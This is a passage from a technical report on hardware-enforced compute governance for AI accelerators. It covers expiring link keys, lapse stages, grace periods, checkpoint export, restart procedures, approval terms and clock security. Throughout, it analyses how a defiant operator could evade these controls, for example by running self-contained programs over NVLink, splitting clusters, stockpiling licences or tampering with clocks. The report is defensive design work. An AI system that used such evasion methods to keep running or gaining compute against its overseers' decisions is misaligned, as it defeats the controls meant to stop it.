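Even then, everything inside the rack keeps working. An NVL72 has about 13 terabytes of accelerator memory, enough to run very large models and to train them slowly. Meta trained its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s. At rated speeds, one rack would need about 13 years to do what those chips did in 54 days. Running a finished model is far more practical. Staff could bring in data on drives and might send the answers out through the monitoring network, since 100,000 words of text a second is less than a megabyte.

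Closing the host links as well would stall ordinary software almost at once, because the host processor loads programs onto the accelerator and tells it when to run each one. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate ten of these small programs, called kernels, per accelerator per second. In an NVL72, however, the connection between host and accelerator is part of the circuit board, so only the manufacturer could realistically put an interlock there.

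An operator who saw the lapse coming might get around this. In principle, a program could repeat its own steps without the host while neighbouring accelerators exchanged results over NVLink. It would need to have its training data in memory already, but text takes up very little space. If a rack manages 7.2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, about 40% of its rated speed, and training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), the rack gets through:

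(7.2 × 10¹⁶ operations/s) ÷ (6 × 405 × 10⁹ operations/token) ≈ 30,000 tokens/s

At four bytes per token, this is about 10 gigabytes of text a day, so a terabyte of spare memory would last 100 days. Hardware faults would probably end the run sooner, because no host could restart it. Llama 3's training had 466 interruptions in 54 days. At the same rate per accelerator, a rack of 72 would run for about 26 days between interruptions. This worst case would take unusual software, but it shows that guarding the host links isn't enough if NVLink stays open.

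With interlocks on the NVLink connections too, the original claim is close to true. Each accelerator can reach only its own memory, so it can keep calculating but can't fetch data from outside, share work or deliver a result. Debugging ports and sensor wiring are minor remaining routes to the chip, which the designer has to disable or restrict. Power consumption varies with the calculation and could leak a little information, but far too slowly to export a model.

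| Guarded links | What stops | What can continue | Data in accelerator memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network cards only | Training across racks; normal outside access | Running models, and small-scale training, inside a rack | The host can copy it to local drives |
| Network cards and host links | New programs and data from the host | A self-contained program spread over neighbouring accelerators | Stuck in the rack, though neighbours can exchange it |
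| All links, including NVLink | All exchange of data | Calculation on each chip alone | Stuck in each chip until the power goes off |

NVLink traffic in an NVL72 passes through separate switches, so a designer could put interlocks in the switches and leave the accelerators unchanged. The enclosure would then also have to protect the cables, because otherwise an operator could connect the accelerators directly to each other.

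Whatever the placement, data left in the accelerator's memory poses a problem. A compliant operator wants to recover it, but an operator who kept computing after the lapse should not benefit from that work. The guard processor treats the accelerator as a black box, so it can't easily distinguish an interrupted training run from three weeks of unapproved work. The simplest solution is to clear the memory by cutting the accelerator's power before the links reopen. Petrie and Aarne use the same step at the start of a monitored workload, and note that the power has to stay off long enough for the contents to fade. This erases the data for both kinds of operator, so a compliant one needs a copy saved elsewhere.

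### The stages of a lapse

An abrupt cutoff would be hard on compliant operators, and it is easy to avoid because the guard processor has the end date from the start. No one has published a full sequence of states for link keys. The sequence below was derived for this report and assumes a 90-day approval, close to the three months that the flexHEG reports use as an example. The intervals are illustrative.

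| State | Trigger | Permitted traffic | Operator's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | More than 14 days left | All approved traffic | Save work at the usual intervals |
| Renewal due | 14 days left | All approved traffic | Request renewal, and chase it if nothing arrives within a day |
| Warning | 24 hours left and no new approval | All approved traffic | Start no long jobs, save and check a full copy of the work, and send users elsewhere |
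| Grace | The term ends with no new approval | Export of saved work only, for up to 12 hours | Finish any export still in progress |
| Links closed | Grace ends | None for the accelerator; the guard processor still accepts approvals and firmware | Find the cause and obtain an approval |
| Restored | A valid new approval arrives | All approved traffic, under new keys | Reload the work and check it |

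If a new approval arrives before the term ends, the device returns to normal without interruption. Most operators should never see the warning state.

The channel to the guard processor has to stay open after the links close, or the first lapse would be permanent. It can be very narrow because approvals are small, and Petrie and Aarne note that approvals can arrive by any route and don't require an internet connection. The guard processor also has to remember its state when the power fails. If it returned to "normal" after every restart, an operator could avoid the cutoff by switching the machine off and on.

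The 13 days between the renewal date and the warning are useful to other parties too. Petrie and colleagues suggest that participants in an agreement renew their commitments before the old ones expire, so that the others notice a missing renewal while the old commitment is still in force. The same would work here. An issuer that has received no renewal request with 14 days left can ask what is wrong. An operator that gets no answer has time to find out whether the issuer refused its request or a message was lost. An issuer that refuses should tell the operator directly.

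A large job stops at the earliest end date among its accelerators. If 16,000 accelerators had approvals ending on random days in a 90-day term, about 178 approvals would expire each day, and a failure to renew any one of them could interrupt the whole run. The accelerators in a job should share an end date, although a single failed renewal can then stop all of them. The software that assigns jobs also needs to read the date, so that it doesn't start a two-week job on hardware with one week of approval left.

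### Saving work before the links close

A checkpoint is a saved copy of everything a training run needs to continue: the model's parameters, some running averages used to update them, and the position in the training data. During training, this state is split across the memory of thousands of accelerators. If every link closes, the state can't be copied off them, and cutting the power before a restart would erase it. The operator might lose it even sooner, because training software typically exits when accelerators stop responding, and the memory contents are then of little use even if they physically survive.

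Large runs already save checkpoints often because hardware often fails. Llama 3's training was interrupted every 2.8 hours on average. A lapse without warning would lose the work done since the last checkpoint. For a run on 16,000 accelerators that saves every half hour, the average loss would be 15 minutes of work, or 4,000 accelerator-hours. Leaving the accelerators idle for a few hours would waste far more.

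The warning has to be long enough for one last checkpoint to reach safety. A common training setup needs about 12 bytes per parameter, with four for the parameter itself and eight for two running averages. This gives an estimated size for a 405-billion-parameter model:

405 × 10⁹ parameters × 12 bytes ≈ 4.9 terabytes

If storage can keep up with a fast network card, at 100 gigabytes a second, the transfer takes:

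(4.9 × 10¹² bytes) ÷ (100 × 10⁹ bytes/s) ≈ 49 seconds

A transfer can fail, so it makes sense to allow for two attempts. Another five minutes should be enough to finish the current training step and check the copy:

minimum warning = 2 × (checkpoint size ÷ usable speed) + 5 minutes

| Model size | Estimated checkpoint | Minimum warning at 100 GB/s | Minimum warning at 10 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 405 billion parameters | 4.9 terabytes | 7 minutes | 21 minutes |
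| 10 trillion parameters | 120 terabytes | 45 minutes | 6.8 hours |

A 24-hour warning covers all of these cases. Most of that time is for people to notice the alert, look for the fault and decide what to shut down. If the guard processor could trigger a checkpoint automatically, about an hour would be enough at most sites.

If the interlocks cover the accelerators' links but not the host's connection to storage, the checkpoint only has to reach the host's memory before they close. An H100 could send all 80 gigabytes of its memory there in under two seconds, and the host could write it to storage after the lapse. If the front-end network cards also have interlocks, the checkpoint has to reach storage before they close, unless the host has enough local drives to hold it.

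Accelerators that run trained models have much less to save, because the model is already in storage. The operator has to let current requests finish and redirect new ones. Redirecting them is easy if there is spare capacity elsewhere, but impossible if approval lapses for all the accelerators at once.

### What to allow during a grace period

A grace period is a limited time after approval lapses during which some or all operation can continue. The easiest version to build allows full operation, because the guard processor just waits before it erases the keys.

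The objection to a grace period at full operation is that operators know about it and can plan around it, so it works like a longer approval term. An 83-day approval with seven days' grace lets a defiant operator run for 90 days, as does a 90-day approval with no grace. The grace period doesn't protect a compliant operator any better either, provided that both versions allow renewal requests from day 83.

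The designer could limit how often an operator may use the grace period, for example to twice a year, and keep the count in memory that the operator can't reset. This prevents an operator from treating the grace period as part of every term. But an operator planning to break away from the approval scheme needs it only once, and would presumably save it until then.

Reporting has a similar gap. The guard processor could log each use of grace, and the issuer could demand an explanation before signing the next approval. This would matter to a company that wants to stay in business, but not to a smuggler who never expects another approval.

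The better approach is to limit what the accelerator can do during the grace period, so that the extra days are less useful to someone who wants to break the rules. This works against smugglers as well as careless companies. The designer still has to decide which functions to leave running.

#### Reduced bandwidth

The interlock could slow the links and leave the keys in place. This should hurt large-scale training more than the use of finished models, because accelerators exchange far more data in training. But only a severe cut in bandwidth would slow training much. Suppose each copy of the 405-billion-parameter model is spread over 128 accelerators, each accelerator sends about 13 gigabytes to other copies per training step, and each step takes six seconds of calculation. At 50 gigabytes a second, the transfer takes about a quarter of a second. If the interlock cuts this to 1 gigabyte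 a second, the transfer takes 13 seconds, and the run continues at between a third and a half of its normal speed despite losing 98% of its bandwidth.

At 10 megabytes a second, a step would take over 20 minutes, and the run would be about 200 times slower. That rate is still plenty for sending text to users. Capping the links between racks at this rate would therefore separate training from ordinary use fairly well, at least with today's usual methods. But some training methods exchange updates much less often, and an operator who expected the cap could switch to one.

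#### Export of checkpoints only

The guard processor could instead erase all ordinary session keys at the end of the term and keep one key that works only for sending data to storage. The accelerators could then neither receive new training data nor exchange results, but an operator who missed the warning could still save the run.

The interlock can't easily tell a checkpoint from other data, but it could cap the total data exported at roughly the size of the accelerator's memory and then close. Saving a checkpoint normally requires instructions from the host, which an export-only rule would block, so the guard processor might have to copy the memory itself. Petrie and Aarne describe network cards that can read accelerator memory directly, but current confidential-computing features prevent outside devices from doing this, so NVIDIA might have to change those features.

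A defiant operator could also use the export to move the run to unguarded accelerators. Petrie and colleagues propose a control that would help, in which model weights leave a device only in encrypted form and only certain other guarded devices can decrypt them. If this control applied during grace, the operator could keep the sealed checkpoint in ordinary storage but could not use it until approval returned. The seal should allow several of the operator's devices to open the checkpoint, in case one breaks. It also has to apply to every checkpoint the operator saves. If the operator already has an unencrypted copy from six hours earlier, sealing the final copy protects only six hours of work.

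#### An extension that someone has to sign

A grace period can require signatures instead of starting automatically. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that new rules should need the signatures of all the approving parties, but that some fraction of them could extend the current rules if negotiations stall. An operator can't count on an extension that somebody has to sign, so this approach avoids the problem with predictable grace. It doesn't help when the connection is broken, because the extension can't get through either.

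For most training sites, the best combination is probably an early renewal date, a 24-hour warning and a grace period that allows only export. There is little reason to allow full operation during the grace period, because the same extra time would serve the same purpose before the end date. Sites that serve users continuously are harder to accommodate, because even a safe shutdown interrupts their service.

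### Why a permanent baseline is hard to build early

Unlike a grace period, a baseline ruleset would let these sites continue with restricted uses indefinitely. Petrie and colleagues describe two forms. One permits any calculation on a cluster too small to be dangerous. The other permits specific workloads that authorities have signed in advance as safe, such as running a particular model with particular safeguards, or a common scientific simulation. They suggest that most chips meant for running finished models could stay on the baseline all the time, so mainly developers would need approvals. A baseline would also limit the issuer's power over operators.

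A baseline cluster fits awkwardly with expiring link keys because it needs working keys after its approval has lapsed. The guard processors would have to create these keys without the issuer, perhaps using the manufacturer's local table of public keys, and refuse to connect to more than a fixed number of peers. They would also need to cap the cluster's outgoing bandwidth, because otherwise an operator with 16,000 accelerators could divide them into 1,000 clusters of 16 and join the clusters over their outside connections. How well the size limit works therefore depends on how fully the interlocks cover the links.

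The main difficulty with a baseline is fixing mistakes in it. Ordinary rules expire, so an operator has to install corrected ones to keep working. The baseline remains in force when the operator installs nothing. If it had a loophole, an operator could refuse the correction, let the approval lapse on purpose and use the loophole for the life of the hardware. Petrie and Aarne call the inability to patch such flaws without users' cooperation a major downside.

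The code would therefore have to be right the first time, which is a lot to ask of an early product. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the first firmware versions might expire after only a month, so that bugs get fixed quickly. The signature check for pre-approved workloads has the same problem. If someone broke the signature algorithm, any workload could pass as safe, and the operator would have no reason to install a replacement.

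Even if the code were perfect, the limits would be hard to choose. According to Petrie and Aarne, a generous baseline would weaken governance, while a very strict one would be almost the same as having no baseline. A limit that is sensible today may also become too loose. Aarne and Petrie raise this concern about a fixed threshold on computing power, since better algorithms could eventually make workloads below it dangerous. Approving specific models has a similar risk, because people may discover what a model can do long after authorities have irrevocably signed it as safe.

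Aarne and Petrie conclude that a baseline would be "technically very challenging" in early versions but that designers could perhaps add it later. This order seems right, because a few years of compulsory updates would expose many of the bugs, and the issuer could then make a small, well-tested part of the rules permanent. Until then, a lapse has to end with the links closed, and operators that can't tolerate this need other protection, such as spare capacity under a separate approval.

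### How two commercial systems handle a missed check-in

NVIDIA and Intel have both sold products that restrict hardware when it fails to check in, but they made nearly opposite choices about what happens next.

NVIDIA's virtual GPU software divides a physical GPU among several virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on one server. Each virtual machine borrows a licence from a licence server. NVIDIA's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide* sets out what happens on its graphics products if no licence arrives:

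- For the first 20 minutes after start-up, the GPU works at full capability.
- After 20 minutes, the software caps the display at 15 frames a second and slows programs that use CUDA, NVIDIA's system for general computing on GPUs.
- After 24 hours, the cap falls to 3 frames a second and CUDA stops working.

A more recent NVIDIA guide keeps the same two deadlines, but the version for AI and other computing work is stricter. According to NVIDIA's *Licensing*, a virtual machine that starts without a licence runs at full capability for 20 minutes, after which the software reduces its computing performance to an idle level. A machine that had a licence but loses contact with the server also slows down once its grace period ends. Full capability returns as soon as the machine obtains a licence.

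The initial 20 minutes make sense for a machine that starts before its network is ready. In an example log in NVIDIA's guide, a virtual machine fails to reach the server, tries again every 10 to 20 seconds and obtains a licence after 71 seconds, so the user would have noticed nothing. The software also displays the licence's expiry date, records failures and can show warnings on screen. A guard processor should do the same.

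Other features would be poor choices for a system that has to resist its owner. The grace period counts from when the virtual machine started, so restarting the machine would apparently begin another 20 minutes. The customer's administrator can set the borrowing period anywhere from ten minutes to seven days (one day by default). For some uses, the software enforces nothing and NVIDIA relies on the contract. These decisions are reasonable for a company collecting fees from businesses that mostly intend to pay, so a designer can learn from them how to make a lapse tolerable but very little about how to make it secure.

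Intel's Anti-Theft Technology was built for laptops whose current user might be a thief. According to Intel, either a local timer or missed server connections could trigger a lockdown. McAfee's *Set the auto-lock timer* explains that the consumer version locked the laptop after 21 days offline by default. The owner could change the number of days on a website, but the change took effect only after the laptop had connected and synchronised, so a thief who kept it offline couldn't extend the deadline. A guard processor should likewise accept changes to its term only in a signed message.

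The laptops locked outright instead of slowing down gradually. Principled Technologies, a testing firm, describes a business version in which a laptop that missed its deadline would not start its operating system, and the data on its drive stayed encrypted. The owner or administrator could restore full access with a recovery token. According to McAfee's *Unlock your device*, consumers could type a password at the start-up screen, restart, and then set the laptop back to normal on the website.

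This is closer to what expiring link keys need, except that they could not use a password. A password protects a laptop because the legitimate owner is trusted and the thief doesn't know it. The legitimate owner of an accelerator may be the person the lock is meant to stop, so only the issuer can hold the equivalent of the recovery token.

Intel discontinued the consumer service in March 2015 and ended support that December. In 2023 it still had a support page for laptops that displayed the lock message after detecting a suspected attack, rather than after missing a check-in. Locks can remain in place after the organisation that operates them is gone, so an issuer that expects to close down should sign a final approval with no end date or arrange for a successor to hold its keys.

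### Restarting after a lapse

NVIDIA can restore full capability immediately because its software only slows the GPU. A lapsed accelerator has no session keys, its host software has probably crashed, and its memory may contain unapproved work. The flexHEG reports do not set out a restart procedure, but most of the steps follow from their protocol for forming a cluster:

1. **Identity check.** The issuer sends a random challenge. The guard processor signs it with its identity key, together with its firmware version, its tamper record and the time of the lapse. This shows that the request comes from a genuine device in its original enclosure.
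2. **Fresh approval.** The issuer signs a new approval. The guard processor checks the signatures, the dates and the minimum firmware version. A device that has been off for months may have missed several updates, in which case it has to install the current firmware before it can accept the approval.
3. **Cleared memory.** The accelerator loses power for long enough to erase its memory. The guard processor has to control or at least measure the power supply, because a defiant operator would prefer to skip this step.
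4. **New keys.** The guard processors form the cluster again with new random session keys. They can't extend the old ones, which no longer exist on an honest device and which an attacker may have copied from a dishonest one.
5. **Reload.** The host loads its programs and the latest checkpoint, compares the checkpoint with a stored hash to confirm that it is complete, and resumes the run.

Clearing the memory is excessive if the links were closed for only a few minutes. An accelerator can't do much unapproved work in that time, and a run whose software survived could continue from where it stopped. The issuer could set a threshold, perhaps ten minutes, below which the guard processor skips clearing the memory. The links would still need new keys, but for a group of 72 this should take well under a second.

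Some accelerators may regain approval before others. The cluster can't include those still waiting, because the other guard processors won't accept their keys. The operator can wait, substitute spares that the approval covers, or restart with fewer accelerators. Training software can usually load a checkpoint onto a different number of machines, though the operator may have to divide the model differently.

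Lapses could also undermine rules that limit the total computation in a training run. In Petrie and Aarne's scheme for counting operations, each accelerator begins a new session with its counter at zero. If a lapse wiped out the earlier total, an operator could let approvals lapse on purpose to divide one very large run into several smaller ones. Their scheme allows exported data to carry a signed certificate of the number of operations used to produce it, and the guard processor could add this number to the new count when the operator reloads the checkpoint.

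If an operator lost the certificate, Petrie and Aarne would treat the checkpoint as unexplained outside data, which either needs an auditor's confirmation or has to wait before it can enter the cluster. They give three months as an example of a suitable delay. The certificate should therefore be part of every routine checkpoint and have at least as many backups as the model.

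## Choosing how long an approval lasts

While an approval is valid, the issuer can't stop the accelerator and the operator can put off installing new rules. A short term limits both problems, but a long one gives people more time to repair a broken connection and reduces the operator's work. O'Gara and colleagues list the right amount of use per licence as an open research question, and the published proposals give example terms without deriving them.

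### Leases in distributed computing

Computer scientists have studied a similar trade-off since the 1980s. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) analysed workstations that keep local copies of files from a central server. A workstation can safely use its copy only if nobody has changed the original. Checking with the server before every read would create a lot of traffic, so the server grants a lease, which guarantees that the file will stay unchanged for a fixed period, such as ten seconds, unless the workstation agrees to a change. If the workstation crashes or the network fails, the server waits for the lease to expire before allowing any change. Similarly, an issuer that can't reach an accelerator needs only to wait for the approval to expire.

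The holder of a lease gets slightly less time than the server grants:

effective term = term − delivery time − allowance for clock error

Delivering an approval took milliseconds in their system, but an issuer made up of several governments might be much slower. If the governments took three days to collect all the signatures on a seven-day approval that had already started, the operator would get only four days of use.

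Gray and Cheriton also calculated how the term affects traffic. For N workstations that each read a file R times a second, the server handles this many messages about renewing leases:

messages per second = 2NR ÷ (1 + R × effective term)

A workstation compiling software made a measured 0.864 reads a second. At that rate, a ten-second lease cuts checking traffic to about 10% of its level without leases. The server's total traffic is then only 4.5% higher than with leases that never expire, so a longer term would save little traffic and prolong the delay after a crash.

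A busy accelerator uses its approval constantly, so R is very large and the formula simplifies to 2N ÷ term, or one request and one reply per accelerator per term. If traffic were the only concern, quite a short term would be better, as the figures for issuer load below confirm. The reason to choose a longer one is that an accelerator loses its links when its approval expires, whereas a workstation with an expired lease just asks the server again.

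Clock errors also matter more for a guard processor than for a workstation using files from a server. If a workstation's clock runs slow, the workstation may keep using a file after the server has let someone else change it. If the clock runs fast, the workstation only sends some extra messages. A guard processor with a slow clock would likewise keep its keys for too long, but one with a fast clock could cut off a compliant operator. Gray and Cheriton assume that clocks are well behaved, which is much less safe to assume when the operator has physical access to them.

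### How long a refused accelerator can keep running

The term is only one part of the stop delay, which is the longest time an accelerator can keep operating after the issuer decides to stop renewing. For approvals with fixed end dates, the formula derived for this report is:

stop delay = remaining term + stored approvals + grace period + clock error

The worst case is an issuer that signs an approval and changes its mind a minute later. Suppose approvals last seven days, the operator may store one more, and the grace period is two days:

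7 + 7 + 2 = 16 days, plus any clock error

An approval nominally lasts a week. But if the operator replaces the stored approval every week and the issuer's decision comes at a random time, the issuer must wait between 9 and 16 days for its decision to take effect, with an average of 12.5.

Early renewal can also lengthen the delay. If an operator renews a 90-day approval 14 days early and the new one starts when the old one ends, the accelerator has 104 days of approved operation left. The issuer can avoid this by counting the 90 days from when it signs, but an operator that keeps renewing 14 days early then has to renew every 76 days.

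The formula doesn't work for approvals that allow a fixed number of clock cycles. Petrie and Aarne warn that an operator could secretly leave a chip idle to save up its allowance. The issuer can then limit how much computing the chip does after a refusal, but not when the chip does it.

How much a 16-day stop delay matters depends on what the issuer wants to prevent. A thief would gain little, because 16 days is about 1.5% of the roughly three-year working life that O'Gara and colleagues assume for an AI accelerator, and even 90 days is only 8%. An operator with a large cluster could do far more. Meta reports that training its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model took about 31 million H100-hours. At the same efficiency, 100,000 H100s would take about 13 days, so their operator could finish such a run before its approvals ended. It therefore makes sense to give larger clusters shorter terms.

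### Published terms and their purposes

The terms in the literature range from half a day to three months, but they serve different purposes:

| Design | Term | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| flexHEG rule updates | Three months as an example; one month for the first versions | Making all operators install current rules |
| Petrie's security blocks | "Days"; two licences a day in one calculation | Stopping unauthorised use while surviving a network failure |
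| Petrie's firmware meter | 10¹⁵ clock cycles, or 6.8 days at 1.7 gigahertz | Enforcing export controls |
| NVIDIA's virtual GPU licences | Seven days after losing contact with the licence server, by default on NVIDIA's cloud service | Enforcing paid licences |

The flexHEG lifetimes are the longest because they mainly concern updates. Aarne and Petrie would lengthen the initial one-month lifetime as the firmware becomes stable, and shorten it again if AI develops so fast that the rules need frequent changes. In their basic scheme, all the approving states must sign each update, so a three-month lifetime means four rounds of negotiation a year.

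Petrie uses the half-day figure for security blocks to estimate how many nonces the chips would generate over five years, rather than as a recommendation. Elsewhere in the paper, he recommends that licences stay valid for days, so that operators have time to restore communication by another route. The two figures are compatible because a chip could renew its licence twice a day and still have several days left on it if the network failed.

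With the firmware meter, a licence lasts 6.8 days if the chip runs constantly at 1.7 gigahertz. If the chip were idle half the time, the same licence would last about two weeks.

Hardware can also set a minimum term. Petrie suggests recording used licences in one-time fuses on existing chips, but estimates that these chips may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits. If each licence used one of 100 bits, a chip with a five-year life could renew only about every 18 days. His design without cryptography uses monthly licences for a similar reason, because each renewal uses up stored secret bits.

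NVIDIA can allow a week of full operation without contact because most of its customers intend to pay. But long terms cause problems even with these customers. NVIDIA warns that if a virtual machine loses power without shutting down properly, the server counts its licence as in use for seven days. Customers who often start and stop test machines can therefore run out of licences, and NVIDIA's solution is a shorter term. An issuer that capped the number of accelerators per operator would have the same problem, because a broken accelerator would count towards the cap until its approval expired.

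### How many approvals the issuer has to sign

The issuer's workload depends on how often accelerators renew, which can be much more often than their approvals end. One million guard processors that renew daily need:

1,000,000 ÷ 86,400 seconds ≈ 12 approvals a second

Petrie's security blocks need far more because each block has its own licence. With 1,000 blocks on each of a million chips and two renewals a day, the total is:

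(1,000,000 × 1,000 × 2) ÷ 86,400 seconds ≈ 23,000 approvals a second

The table also shows how much data the issuer would send if it signed each approval separately with SLH-DSA, a hash-based scheme that has large signatures but suits hardware that can't be updated.

| One million accelerators | Renewal interval | Approvals a second | Signature data a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One guard processor each | 90 days | 0.13 | 4 kilobytes |
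| One guard processor each | 7 days | 1.7 | 49 kilobytes |
| One guard processor each | 1 day | 12 | 345 kilobytes |
| One guard processor each | 1 hour | 278 | 8.3 megabytes |
| 1,000 security blocks each | 12 hours | 23,000 | 690 megabytes |

A small group of servers could easily handle daily renewals, but the requests would come in bursts. If a million guard processors all reconnected within ten minutes after an outage, the issuer would receive about 1,700 requests a second. Random delays between attempts would spread the requests out.

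For files that many workstations use and that rarely change, Gray and Cheriton describe using a single lease to cover a whole directory. The server regularly broadcasts an extension to all the workstations. To change a file, it leaves the directory's lease out of the next broadcast and waits for the lease to expire. An issuer could similarly broadcast a signed list of all the accelerators that may continue, leaving out any it wanted to stop, which would need one signature instead of a million. However, a broadcast can't answer a separate nonce from each accelerator, so this method depends on a trustworthy clock.

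Human review is a tighter limit than server capacity, since no committee can review 12 requests a second. Petrie's firmware paper suggests that the regulator could immediately sign requests from chips it has already authorised. Officials would then decide only which operators belong on the authorised list, and software would sign the requests. The stop delay would start when officials removed an operator from the list, so it would not include the time they spent deciding.

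### Short-lived keys under a longer approval

Guard processors have to replace session keys every few hours for cryptographic reasons. Under a 90-day approval, a guard processor can keep creating new four-hour keys until the approval expires, so the short key lifetime doesn't let the issuer stop an accelerator within four hours. Short-lived keys do limit the damage from a stolen key, because each one decrypts less traffic.

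*Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents, has a similar division. A slow online process signs a compute licence with a budget, and a fast local process measures each use of the model against that budget. Because the local process works without a network connection, it continues to enforce the last signed budget even if the authorities have since changed their minds.

The inner layer can shorten the stop delay only if it needs something new from the issuer. *Using Leases to Support Server-Driven Consistency in Large-Scale Systems* (Yin, Alvisi and colleagues) describes a method that would suit this, called "volume leases". A computer must hold a long lease on each file and a short lease on the whole group of files. Renewing the short lease takes a single message, however many files there are. In a simulation based on records of web traffic, volume leases reduced server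 messages by 40% compared with a standard lease method.

An issuer could give each accelerator a 90-day approval and each site a one-hour pass, and the guard processors would keep their keys only while both were valid. For a million accelerators spread over 1,000 sites, the issuer would sign about 0.28 passes a second, compared with 278 approvals a second if it renewed each accelerator hourly. A pass could also list individual accelerators that had to stop. This two-layer design appears to be new among published proposals, though it combines familiar parts.

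It makes frequent renewal cheaper but doesn't make outages any less harmful:

| Inner layer under a 90-day approval | Longest stop delay | Longest outage it can survive |
|---|---|---|
| Guard processors create new keys themselves | 90 days | 90 days |
| Keys depend on a one-hour pass from the issuer | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Keys depend on the pass, but the 90-day approval is enough if no pass arrives | 1 hour if the operator stays connected; 90 days if not | 90 days |

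These figures assume no stored approvals, grace period or clock error. The fallback in the last row combines a fast stop with a long tolerance for outages only if the operator would rather stop than be caught disconnecting. Any other operator that expected a refusal could unplug the connection.

### Stockpiled approvals

The stop-delay formula assumes that the issuer knows how many approvals the operator has stored. Petrie points out that chip owners could save up licences and keep running their chips after the regulator stops issuing new ones. This is easiest when a licence grants clock cycles and has no end date. If the issuer sends enough licences for constant use, an operator that leaves its chips idle half the time will save enough in a year to run them constantly for six months.

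Petrie's remedy is for the regulator to issue more licences only after receiving proof that the chip has used its earlier ones. With link keys, the guard processor could sign a report containing the serial number of the last approval it used and the allowance it had left. The issuer would compare this with its own records and withhold the next approval if more than, say, one was still unused. An operator could send no report and claim that its accelerators were lost in transit, but it would then get no more approvals, so its stock of them couldn't grow.

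Power cuts limit some kinds of stockpiling. In Petrie's firmware design, a chip that loses power also loses whatever remains of its current licence, but keeps any unused licences in its permanent memory. In his security-block design, each new licence adds to an allowance that returns to zero when the power goes off. An operator could still build up a large allowance on a chip that stayed on. The simplest fix would be to cap the allowance in the circuit, though Petrie doesn't specify a cap. With the 6.8-day licence, a compliant operator who restarts a chip at a random time also loses 3.4 days of approved use on average.

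Fixed end dates are better if the guard processor has a reliable clock, because unused time then expires by itself. The issuer still has to count any approvals it has signed for future dates.

### Setting the term

A designer can work out the range of acceptable terms from the required stop delay and the tolerated outage. The required stop delay depends on the harm an operator could do after a refusal. The tolerated outage is the longest loss of contact that a compliant site should be able to survive. The procedure below, derived for this report, assumes that each new approval runs from the time of signing and counts any stored approvals as part of the term.

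1. Choose how often accelerators will renew. Once a day is a reasonable starting point because it costs the issuer little.
2. Calculate the longest acceptable term: required stop delay − grace period − clock error.
3. Calculate the shortest acceptable term: tolerated outage + renewal interval + clock error. The renewal interval is included because the connection might fail just before a renewal.
4. If the longest term exceeds the shortest, choose one between them. Otherwise, the requirements conflict.
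5. Check that the term gives operators enough time to test and install a compulsory update, and that the signers can reach their decisions in time.

The grace period appears only in the calculation of the longest term because it is safest to assume that a violator can use it and a compliant operator can't. The examples below use daily renewal, a 12-hour grace period and a clock error of 0.1 days.

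| Site | Required stop delay | Tolerated outage | Longest term | Shortest term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small research cluster | 30 days | 14 days | 29.4 days | 15.1 days |
| Large training cluster | 7 days | 3 days | 6.4 days | 4.1 days |
| Large cluster with a poor connection | 3 days | 14 days | 2.4 days | 15.1 days |

For the research cluster, an approval term of about 22 days leaves a week's margin in both directions, which is useful because both requirements are partly guesses. For the large training cluster, five days would work.

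No approval term works for the cluster with the poor connection. With these settings, the required stop delay has to exceed the tolerated outage by at least 1.7 days. Better cryptography can't remove this gap, because the guard processor can't distinguish an outage from a refusal. Approvals obtained in advance don't help either, because they add their full length to the stop delay.

Shortening the outage is usually the best solution. Petrie suggests emergency routes such as satellite links or carrying the licences on a storage device. If a courier could always deliver an approval within a day, the tolerated outage would fall from 14 days to one, and the shortest term would fall to 2.1 days. A term of 2.1 to 2.4 days would then meet both requirements, with very little margin.

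If there is no backup route, the issuer could set different expiry periods for different links. Keys for traffic between racks might expire after two days, while keys for traffic within a rack and for its connection to users might last 15 days. Refusing renewal would then stop the largest training runs within the required three days, and an outage would not interrupt models that each fit on one rack. However, a defiant operator could keep running those models for about two weeks.

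If that is too risky, one requirement has to be relaxed. A training site should probably accept a shorter tolerated outage, since with regular checkpoints it loses little except idle time when it is interrupted. For a site that runs an essential service, a longer stop delay may be better, provided that the issuer limits how many accelerators get the longer term.

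## Measuring time when the operator may interfere with the clock

An approval that expires on 1 March will still be accepted after that date if the clock on the accelerator's guard processor reads February. The operator could stop or reset the clock by cutting the power, change its speed by heating or cooling the room, and block any message that would correct it.

Petrie and Aarne list accurate timekeeping as a requirement for flexHEG and say that the guard processor needs a reliable real-time clock, but they don't explain how to keep it reliable when the operator has the hardware. Most solutions come from security chips, internet time protocols and research on secure processors. Timekeeping is easier here than in many of those fields because approvals last for days, so an error of a few minutes does little harm. The design still has to limit errors in both directions.

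### How much drift matters

Most electronic clocks count the vibrations of a quartz crystal. An ordinary crystal might be wrong by 20 parts per million (ppm). Over a 90-day approval, this adds up to:

90 days × 86,400 s/day × 20 ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ 156 seconds

Temperature can make clock error worse. A typical watch crystal is most accurate at about 25 °C and runs slow at higher or lower temperatures. At 85 °C it loses about 122 ppm, or 16 minutes over 90 days. Petrie and Aarne suggest putting temperature sensors in the enclosure to detect tampering, and the same sensors could detect attempts to slow the clock.

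The worked examples for choosing a term allowed 0.1 days, or 2.4 hours, for clock error. That is about nine times the loss at 85 °C, so neither ordinary drift nor a hot room should matter much. A stopped clock is far more serious, because every month it is stopped adds a month to the approval. A clock that resets to its date of manufacture might never reach the end date.

Clocks with an adjustable speed are also a risk. The Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a standard security chip found in most PCs, has one. According to Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and Simonet-Boulogne (2025), in *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol*, an attacker who owns a TPM can make its clock run up to 32.5% fast or slow. At the slow extreme, a 90-day approval would last:

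90 days ÷ (1 − 0.325) ≈ 133 days

A guard processor should either have no setting for its clock speed or accept changes to that speed only in messages signed by the issuer.

### Four ways to measure a term

| Method | What it measures | When power is lost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery-backed clock | Calendar time | Keeps running until the battery is empty | The battery dies, or someone resets or replaces the clock |
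| Cycle counter | Time since the last restart | Returns to zero | Time spent switched off doesn't count |
| Usage allowance | Work done | Any unused part disappears, unless secure memory records it | The operator saves it up or tampers with the meter |
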